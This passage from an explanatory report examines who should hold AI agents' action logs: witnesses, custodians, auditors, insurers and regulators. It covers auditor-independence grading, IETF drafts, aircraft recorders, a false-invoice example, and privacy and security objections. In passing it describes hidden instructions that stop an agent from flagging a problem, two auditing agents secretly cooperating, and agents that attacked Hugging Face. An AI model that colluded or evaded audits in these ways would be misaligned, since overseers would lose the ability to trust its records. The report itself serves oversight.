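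The model provider's copy of an agent's requests would be most useful as a check on the operator's log. But the provider would have to keep that copy for more than 30 days, and the provider has its own conflict of interest when the model may be at fault.

A witness depends on the operator's money too, but this matters less than it would for an auditor, because a corrupt witness can't alter entries it doesn't have. It could sign two conflicting versions of a log, but a client can guard against that by requiring signatures from several witnesses.

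An auditor can judge from the entries whether the company kept its promises, if the evidence still exists. Zhao therefore recommends that the parties agree on four things before anyone reads a record: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. A contract with any custodian could include the same list. Without it, a client could pay for years of storage and then find that nobody had kept the permission records.

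An insurer can influence operators without a new law by making proper logging a condition of cover. However, its interests differ from the client's. Before it accepts a claim, it benefits from finding that the operator broke the terms of the policy, and once it accepts that it must pay, it benefits from keeping the operator's liability small. A client would want a contractual right to the log that doesn't depend on the insurer's view of the case.

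A regulator could have the strongest powers, as the EU's AI Office does for some systems, but it is less suited to storing every operator's logs. Anthropic alone had to search 481 million transcripts for one investigation, and few public agencies could read that much material. A regulator could instead require companies to use an outside custodian and take the records itself only when it has a reason to.

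The other side of a transaction could also keep a copy. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. In the paper's design, the user, the agents and outside services each record their own part, and a shared identifier links the records. Each agent may also send its records to the agents it deals with, so that several companies hold part of the record. No single company could then secretly rewrite all of it, but this only works for actions that involve somebody else.

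### Grading an auditor's independence

An outside custodian doesn't guarantee a good audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales: who controls the auditor, what technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence undetected.

| Score | Who controls the auditor | Shared technology | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
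| 1 | Another team in the same company | Different model version, but shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate firm that the company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed log with an outside witness |
| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and fixed-rule checks that anyone can repeat | Records written inside attested hardware |

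The lowest score determines the grade. An auditor appointed by a regulator gets a 0 if it runs the same model as the company's agent, because a trick that works on one will probably work on the other. If a company won't disclose what technology it uses, the score for shared technology can't go above 1.

Shared technology matters because auditors increasingly use AI agents to check other agents. Adding more checking agents may not help much. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study of nine AI judges from seven model families, whose verdicts together carried about as much information as two independent votes.

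Their best-known result is that, in their model, a conventional internal audit finds and reports 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle detect. In this audit, the company's own audit team uses a second agent from the same model family to check the first, and both work from ordinary provider logs.

The figure can be worked out from 100 faults that the first agent missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90 of the misses come from a weakness that both agents share, so the second agent misses those too. It catches an average of about 9.9 of the other ten. They also assume that an internal team reports 60 percent of what it finds, so about 5.9 of the 100 faults are reported.

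This figure is calculated from stated assumptions, and nobody has measured it in a real company. If the shared weakness accounts for 80 to 95 percent of misses and the team reports 40 to 80 percent of its findings, the result ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 percent. The model leaves out anything the human auditors discover through their own tests, so it probably understates what a capable team would find.

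The 5.9 percent covers two kinds of fault: a hidden instruction that stops an agent from flagging a problem, and a duplicate invoice with altered payment details. The same audit finds none of the cases in which an operator rewrites the log or the two agents secretly cooperate. These zeros follow from an assumption that ordinary provider logs hold no usable trace of such cases, so they don't depend on the 90 and 60 percent figures.

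The model is more useful for comparing ways to improve an audit. Suppose a company scores 1 on every scale, and an attacker chooses whichever of the four faults the audit is worst at finding. The detection rate is then zero. It stays at zero if the company hires a more independent auditor or switches to a completely different model, but better evidence raises it to 17.4 percent. A witness can improve the evidence that much without seeing any entries, so a company should probably secure its logs before paying for a more independent auditor.

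Grading an audit by its lowest score is crude because it can rank the audit below one that finds fewer faults. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an internal team with a different model and attested records finds 51.6 percent of the worst-case faults but gets a grade of 1. An audit that scores 2 on every scale gets a grade of 2 but finds 45.8 percent. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this problem and want auditors to publish all three scores along with the grade. Their model also has no penalty for false alarms, so an auditor who flagged everything would look excellent.

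Existing rules mostly address the first scale. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but its definition of an independent auditor covers only the auditor's relationship with the company. A British government toolkit from September 2026 recommends testing by people independent of the project team, but those people could still use the project's AI model and rely on logs that the team could rewrite.

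### Proposals and their status

Several people have submitted specifications for outside custody to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit such a document, known as an Internet-Draft. An individual's draft has no official status as a standard, and each version expires after six months unless someone updates or replaces it.

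Emirdag's draft defines the custodian's role most clearly. The operator signs a record of every important action, including every payment, and sends it to an "Evidence Custodian" with no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. The custodian returns a receipt and may never delete, change or reorder the records it accepts. It receives hashes of the agent's inputs and results, with optional summaries, so it knows more than a witness but can't reconstruct everything the agent saw. The operator's software still captures the actions, so the record may be incomplete. Emirdag works for a company called VERIDIC. The draft was set to expire on 15 October 2026.

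Sharif's draft would require a high-risk system to write one record before it moves money, with the decision to allow the payment, and another afterwards with the result. A log written only after a payment can't prove that anyone checked the payment first. The records contain hashes instead of the agent's inputs. The draft recommends a separate recorder for agents with stronger identity checks but lets other agents keep their own records. This version of the draft expires on 19 February 2027.

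*The Agent Record* (1F916 Maintainer, 2026) proposes a design that assumes the party storing the log may be dishonest. A registry keeps each agent's log, and outside witnesses sign the log's checkpoints and publish their signatures where the registry can't change them. The registry should also return a signed receipt for each entry it accepts. If the entry never appears in the log, whoever holds the receipt can publish it as evidence that the registry left the entry out.

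One registry already runs this system for more than 600 agents, with a checkpoint every five minutes. But no independent developer has yet rebuilt the checking program from the specification. Two outsiders reviewed the existing program, and each found a case in which it accepted a key supplied in the file it was checking. A forger could have signed a false record and included the key that made it look genuine. The project fixed the flaws, but they show that outsiders need to test a custodian's software as much as its records.

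The draft by Kühlewind (Ericsson) and Birkholz (the research institute Fraunhofer SIT) also comes from individuals and expires in March 2027. It allows the company that runs an agent to record it too, but warns that the recorder might then collude with the agent. The remedy is either to use an independent recorder or to register each record promptly in a log that an outsider can check.

A related draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), has gone further. An IETF working group adopted it and replaced it with its own draft, which Zhao found requires tamper-evident audit records. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change a lot before it becomes a standard.

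Some of the software is already available. Halo-record, a free package by the developer Brian Kuan, records each of an agent's actions in a hash-chained file, with hashes and redacted summaries in place of the raw data. Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service. In Help Net Security's article *Halo-record*, he says software vendors would volunteer "because it closes deals", since a customer's security team can test the file itself instead of accepting the vendor's word.

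That motive is plausible, but it comes from someone with a service to sell. By Kuan's own account, most of the people trying Halo-record are engineers and security researchers, and insurers are only starting to ask about such logs. Customers with little bargaining power may also never have the chance to ask for them.

Agent Flight Recorder has the best figures on the time and storage that logging takes. The full system took a little over twice as long as plain logging to record a typical event, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Most of the test events were synthetic, and only 38 actions, from five runs of a coding agent, were real.

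Bindschaedler and colleagues use a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, instead of a chosen witness. The price depends on how often the operator publishes a checkpoint to it. At one event per second, a checkpoint after every ten events costs $22.95 per 100,000 events and leaves ten seconds in which to rewrite the log unnoticed. A checkpoint after every 1,000 events costs 23 cents but leaves about 17 minutes. The researchers measured the computing work on a test network and estimated the fees, so actual prices will vary.

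Recording a checkpoint every 100 events would cost about $84 a year for an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day. Storing and protecting the log's contents would probably cost far more, as would paying someone to read them. The main advantage of a public blockchain is that two companies in a dispute needn't have agreed beforehand on a witness they both trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that such a witness may be cheaper and simpler for companies that can agree on one.

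A log's structure also affects how quickly an outsider can search it. In one staged incident, a text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of which was the safety check the investigator wanted. Agent Flight Recorder stores such checks in a separate field, and a search of that field returned only the right entry.

### Aircraft recorders

For decades, an outside party has taken custody of airlines' flight records only after something goes wrong. US airlines buy and maintain the flight data recorders and cockpit voice recorders on their aircraft, and federal rules determine what these must capture. After an accident, the airline must preserve the recorders until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and is funded by Congress, takes custody.

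The airline and the aircraft's manufacturer usually take part in the NTSB's investigation because their engineers understand the aircraft. They can't send lawyers, and the NTSB decides what the evidence means. An investigator of AI agents would need similar help from the operator and the provider to understand an unfamiliar harness.

Although the NTSB holds cockpit recordings, federal law forbids it to release the audio, which may contain a crew's last words. But it must publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports. People who sue over a crash can get the audio only if a judge decides that they need it for a fair trial, and the judge then limits who may hear it. The law protects the pilots' privacy without letting the airline decide what the public learns. Most American police departments,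 by contrast, have decided for themselves how to protect privacy in their footage and what the public learns from it.

An investigator can still arrive too late to recover a recording. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours, and nobody switched it off in time after the landing, so it recorded over the whole emergency. Congress passed a law that year requiring recorders on new airliners to keep 25 hours.

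Agent logs would need more protection than that before an investigator arrives. An air crash is hard to hide, and airline staff can't easily edit a sealed recorder in the wreckage. An agent's mistake may go unnoticed for weeks while the operator has full control of the log. So having an investigator take custody of the log after an incident would work best if the operator had already been sending checkpoints to a witness and was required to keep the entries for long enough.

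### One false invoice, three arrangements

Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses an agent to pay its clients' bills. A fraudster sends an invoice that looks like one from a client's regular supplier but has a different bank account number. At 10:20 one morning the agent pays $40,000 of the client's money into that account. The client finds out five weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money.

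The firm had promised that an employee would approve every payment to a new account, but nobody approved this one. At 10:50 an employee noticed the mistake and added a false log entry, timestamped 10:19, to show an approval. The bank's records prove that the payment happened, but they don't cover what happened inside the firm.

In the first arrangement, the firm keeps the log and sends a witness a checkpoint every hour. In the second, an outside custodian receives an encrypted copy of each entry within seconds, and any two of the firm, the client and an arbitrator can open it together. In the third, an independent payments company runs a gateway that all payments pass through, and employees approve payments by signing in to the gateway directly. After a complaint, an investigator paid by the firm's insurer can copy the gateway's records.

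| | Checkpoints with a witness | Encrypted copy with a custodian | Outside payment gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could omit an entry? | The firm | The firm | The payments company |
| Who could alter an entry? | The firm, until the next checkpoint | The firm, until it sends the entry | The payments company |
| Who could delay access? | The firm | The custodian, or the arbitrator by withholding a key | The payments company |
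| Who could read the record? | The firm | The firm; the client and arbitrator together | The payments company and the investigator |

The witness would not expose the false approval, because the employee added it ten minutes before the 11:00 checkpoint and the log would pass every later check. If the employee had waited until the client complained, the checkpoint would have revealed the change. Checkpoints every minute would have left less time to change the log undetected, but the client would still need the firm to hand over the log.

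The custodian's copy would expose the employee, because the entry is timed 10:19 but the custodian received it at 10:50, half an hour after the payment. The client and the arbitrator could open the copy without the firm's help. Their keys should open only this client's entries, so that they can't read about the firm's other clients.

The gateway's record would show a payment to a new account and no approval. Better still, the payments company could refuse to send money to a new account until an employee had approved it, which might have saved the $40,000. But the client would have to trust the payments company. The client could check the bank's statement for payments missing from the gateway's record, but the statement couldn't confirm the approvals. If employees signed each approval with their own keys, the payments company couldn't forge one.

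Now suppose an employee did approve the payment at 10:19, after a quick look at a convincing invoice. All three arrangements could preserve a record of that approval. The gateway's record alone wouldn't show whether the agent had warned the employee about the new account number. The agent's log might, if the harness recorded what appeared on the employee's screen. Even then, the log wouldn't show whether the employee had read the warning.

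## What are the arguments against giving agent logs to an outsider?

Critics of giving the logs to an outsider can argue that we can learn little about companies that run AI agents from police departments. They can also accept the comparison but argue that sharing the logs would do more harm than leaving them with the operator.

### Police departments and private companies

One argument is that the evidence from police footage supports opening a government's files but not a private company's. American police officers can stop, search and shoot people, and nobody can switch to a competing police department. Taxpayers fund the cameras, and public-records laws generally presume that people may see what their government does. A bookkeeping firm has no such powers or duties. Its clients chose it, can leave it, and can ask for contracts that give them access to its AI agent's logs.

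The objection holds for the general public. The public's claim to see footage of a police shooting does not give strangers a good claim to read a law firm's agent logs. But a job applicant rejected by an employer's hiring agent never chose that agent, and Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's tests. Outsiders affected in this way need the relevant part of the log, or an investigator who can read it for them. The objection also fails when government agencies use agents, for example to decide who gets benefits.

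Another difference is that police officers often control when their cameras record, whereas an agent doesn't own its log. A department that exposes an officer's misconduct may also face a lawsuit and a fight with the union, while an operator can replace a faulty agent without firing anyone. If the agent's mistakes cost the operator money, the operator has a good reason to look for them in the log.

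That reason is much weaker when someone else bears the loss. In the false-invoice example, the missing $40,000 belonged to the client, so the bookkeeping firm would benefit if the log showed an approval. An operator may study a log carefully to improve its agent and still hide what it finds. Cruise, similarly, had video of its car dragging a pedestrian but left the dragging out of its reports.

The provider and the operator may also check each other. If a document leaks, each would rather the other took the blame, so each has a reason to expose a false log the other kept. Axon, which only stores police footage, has no comparable reason to challenge a department's account. Of the differences between the two cases, this one probably does the most to weaken the argument from police footage.

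However, the provider may delete its copy within 30 days or never keep one. It may not want to accuse a paying customer, and the two companies may prefer to settle quietly. Sometimes the provider is also the operator. A provider could keep a hash of each request for several years instead of the request itself. It could then check a transcript that the operator produced later, but it couldn't recover one that the operator had lost.

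### What courts can already obtain

A new custodian may seem unnecessary because customers can negotiate for logs, insurers can require them and courts can order companies to produce them. A dispute over ChatGPT conversations shows how well such court orders can work. These conversations are not agent logs, but they raise many of the same problems.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI systems, and other publishers joined the case. The publishers wanted chat logs that might show ChatGPT reproducing their work. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve all its output logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise chats that users wanted deleted. In its later answers, OpenAI did not say whether it would preserve those chats without an order. In May, Wang ordered the company to keep all output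 logs it would otherwise delete, even if "numerous privacy laws and regulations" required deletion (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

That duty ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement between the parties. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

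The publishers also asked to read 120 million of the conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, which it estimated would take about 12 weeks to anonymise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers. Wang rejected this, and a district judge upheld the decision in January 2026, as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes the three privacy safeguards Wang relied on: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an order restricting how the publishers could use the material.

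So a court can protect privacy without letting a company choose the evidence against itself. But the January ruling came two years into the publishers' lawsuit and did not end the dispute. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted chat logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They also alleged that OpenAI had collected about 78 million anonymised conversations before the lawsuit began, as Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. These are allegations, not findings by the court. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* states that the company complied with the order to produce the conversations, and it rejects an earlier accusation that OpenAI destroyed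 data.

Courts are therefore an alternative for a party that can afford years of litigation, if the logs still exist. The bookkeeping firm's client would soon spend more than $40,000 on lawyers.

### Differences that strengthen the police lesson

Some differences between agents and police make outside custody of agent logs easier or more useful. A harness can record each entry and send it to an outsider immediately, without anyone pressing a button or uploading a file.

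Text logs are also small enough to copy easily. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) studied 45 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software, many of them spread over more than a day. The 102,233 records took up 76.1 megabytes, or about 1.7 megabytes per session. At that rate, a company running 1,000 sessions a day would produce about 620 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

A false log entry is usually easier to create than a convincing fake video, because it may take only a line of typing. An agent's mistakes are also easier to miss than a police killing, so an early outside copy is more valuable for agent logs than for police footage.

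### Private data and secrets in the logs

The privacy objection is harder to answer. An agent's log can contain anything the agent read, including medical records, unsigned contracts and passwords. Khan and K S found text resembling passwords or access keys in 1,326 records from 16 of the 45 sessions. They were highly confident that 208 of the matches were access tokens, although these were only five tokens, repeated many times. A custodian with the raw logs could have used any token that was still valid to enter other systems.

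Secrets can also get into logs by accident. LiteLLM makes software that routes requests to AI models, and its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a bug that could copy customers' access keys into logs and monitoring records as plain text. Anyone with access to the monitoring system could then read them.

Users may never have agreed to share anything with the custodian, even a trustworthy one. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies had reviewed millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A law firm's clients could make the same complaint if the firm sent its agent's full logs to a custodian. The logs could also reveal trade secrets, such as the firm's prices and the instructions it gave the agent.

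Privacy is a strong argument against routinely giving an outsider a full, readable copy of the log. But it doesn't justify leaving every decision to the operator, because the people whose data are in the log may themselves need it after a mistake.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and lets people ask for its erasure in some circumstances. It makes exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. A log that nobody can delete anything from is hard to reconcile with these rules. Oswal (2026) warns in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* that systems for controlling agents tend to collect their customers' most heavily regulated data in the component that is hardest to change.

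The law doesn't forbid outside custody, but the custodian would need a defined purpose, a deletion date and a way to suspend deletion when someone complains. The EU will also require companies to keep some logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, but not before December 2027. Wang's order in the ChatGPT dispute shows what can happen without agreed limits. It preserved chats that people had deleted and that had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

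### A second target for attackers

A custodian that holds logs for many companies is an attractive target. METR, which has examined private material from both OpenAI and Anthropic, had two security incidents in the first half of 2026. METR (2026) reports that in March attackers stole one of its access keys and used about $600,000 worth of AI services over three weeks. In May, attackers probed its public systems while a bug in its transcript viewer exposed a database of unpublished tests, where METR had also accidentally put some sensitive output from AI models. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it or taken any private data.

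The same month, hackers got into a cloud account at Braintrust, a company that monitors its customers' AI systems. They probably gained access to the keys that customers use to pay for AI models, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*. The breach affected at least one customer. Jaime Blasco, an executive at the security company Nudge Security, said such tools become a "credential warehouse".

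Companies that keep their own records also leak them. Fortune (2025) reported that the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left some chat histories open to the internet. The app Chat & Ask AI exposed hundreds of millions of private messages, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. An outside custodian might well have better security than a small operator.

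The operator usually keeps its own copy of the log, so giving the custodian a copy adds to the risk of a leak, even if the custodian is more careful. Suppose the operator has a 2 percent chance of a leak each year and the custodian has a 1 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them leaks the log rises from 2 percent to about 3 percent. That increase may be worth accepting for an agent that makes large payments, but not for one that schedules meetings.

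### The cost of reading logs

Reading logs takes far more work than storing them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions in five days. Help Net Security calculated that a person reading one action a minute would need twelve days without a break. An AI system could read them faster, but the custodian would have to check its work. If people need to see the logs, someone may have to remove private details first, as OpenAI did with the ChatGPT sample.

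A custodian can avoid most of this cost by storing logs unread and paying investigators to review them only when someone complains. However, it would then find no problems on its own, just as a police department learns little from footage that nobody watches.

### Why operators might log less

An operator that expects an outsider to read its log may record less. This would be worse than leaving the log with the operator, because nobody would have the missing details.

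The ChatGPT dispute shows that this worry is reasonable. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) assured business customers with zero-retention agreements that the preservation order didn't affect them, because the company had never stored their prompts or its answers. Any company worried about lawsuits could see why such an agreement would help. The software developer Simon Willison thought that paying customers might move to providers that could still keep their promises to delete data. Businesses' objections to Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, which the company later dropped, also suggest that some operators would resist letting an outsider hold copies of their logs.

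Logging less can also hurt the operator. A firm with no record of an approval will struggle to defend itself if a client wrongly accuses it. Clients, insurers and the law can also require a minimum set of entries, although the EU's logging rules leave most of the contents open. Nobody has measured how much less operators would record if an outsider held the logs. The risk is probably greatest for voluntary schemes and for material that no rule requires, such as an agent's reasoning, which an operator could stop recording without breaking any promise.

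### Who pays the custodian

A custodian that depends on an operator's fees may hesitate to release anything that embarrasses the operator, because it could lose the contract and other customers. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that audited companies pay for most third-party audits of algorithms today, so an outside custodian would probably face the same pressure.

One remedy is to let a regulator or an industry fund choose the custodian and pay it from a levy. Another is to give the custodian very little discretion, for example through a contract that requires it to give clients every entry about their own accounts within ten days of a request. The operator would then have less to gain by influencing the custodian, though it could still press for narrow rules when the parties write the contract. Public funding wouldn't remove the problem completely either, since New York's review board came under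 pressure from the mayor's office even though it was outside the police department.

### What the remedies give up

Several measures can reduce the harm to privacy and security, but each makes the outside record less useful in some way.

| Remedy | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes held outside | The contents of the log | An outside copy to read if the operator refuses access or loses the file |
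| Encryption with split keys | The contents, unless enough keyholders act together | Quick access; keyholders may refuse or lose their keys |
| Custody after an incident | Records of ordinary work | Evidence that disappears before anyone notices a problem |
| Narrow fields | Names, documents and passwords | Details that nobody expected to need |
| Short retention | Old personal data | Evidence of harm that people discover late |

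Hashes protect privacy best. Khan and K S built a hash-chained record that contained none of the agents' content or the suspected passwords. At 15.2 megabytes, it was a fifth of the size of the original logs. But an outsider can use such a record only to check a log that somebody else produces.

Suppose the operator and two other parties each hold a key to the log. If opening it takes all three keys, nobody can read it in secret unless all three holders are dishonest, but the operator can block access by withholding its key. Requiring only two keys prevents any one holder from blocking access, but allows two dishonest holders to read the log in secret.

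*TRUST* (2026) proposes dividing access more finely. Each auditor would receive the keys to one step of an AI system's reasoning and the steps immediately before it, so no auditor could read the whole record. This protects trade secrets, but an auditor might miss a harm that is only clear from many steps together. For example, an agent could read a confidential file early in a task and email part of it to a stranger much later.

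An outsider can even check encrypted data without decrypting them. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) describes a system in which the user's side prepares and encrypts a summary of what the agent plans to do. An outside service runs an agreed safety check on the encrypted summary, and the user's side decrypts the result. Because the service can't read the summary, it can't notice if a dishonest user left out something important, or follow up a suspicion with a different check.

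If an outsider takes custody of the logs only after an incident, most harmless activity stays private, but someone has to decide what counts as an incident. If the operator decides, it has much the same power as a police department that decides which footage to release. A complaint from an affected person should therefore be enough to stop the operator from deleting the relevant entries. Even then, the complaint may come too late. The client in the false-invoice example took five weeks to discover the loss, and a model provider with a 30-day limit would have deleted its copy by then.

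Oswal describes a way for the operator to send out less data while keeping the log linked to the full record. The software sends some fields unchanged, such as the number of attachments to an email. It replaces others with less revealing information, giving only the domain of an email address, or a yes or no for whether a payee is on an approved list. Everything else stays with the operator. Before removing anything, the software hashes the original details and puts the hash in the log. Anyone who later obtains the details can check them against the hash, and the operator can change which fields it discloses without invalidating older entries.

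In the false-invoice example, this log could show a payment to an unapproved payee without revealing who the client was. It would be less useful in Zhao's case, where the firm's policy requires approval of each email's exact recipient. A domain could show that the email went outside the firm but not which address received it. The operator's software also computes the hash, and Oswal accepts that it could report a false one. Narrowing a log can also fail by accident, as when one of Oswal's first attempts to remove an identifier left it in place.

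A short retention period need not break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes and the decisions the system made. An auditor can still verify the chain and see that the system allowed an action, but can no longer read the details. The right period depends on how long people take to discover harm. Six months would have been enough for the client with the false invoice, but not for the rejected job applicant who first suspected discrimination seven months later.
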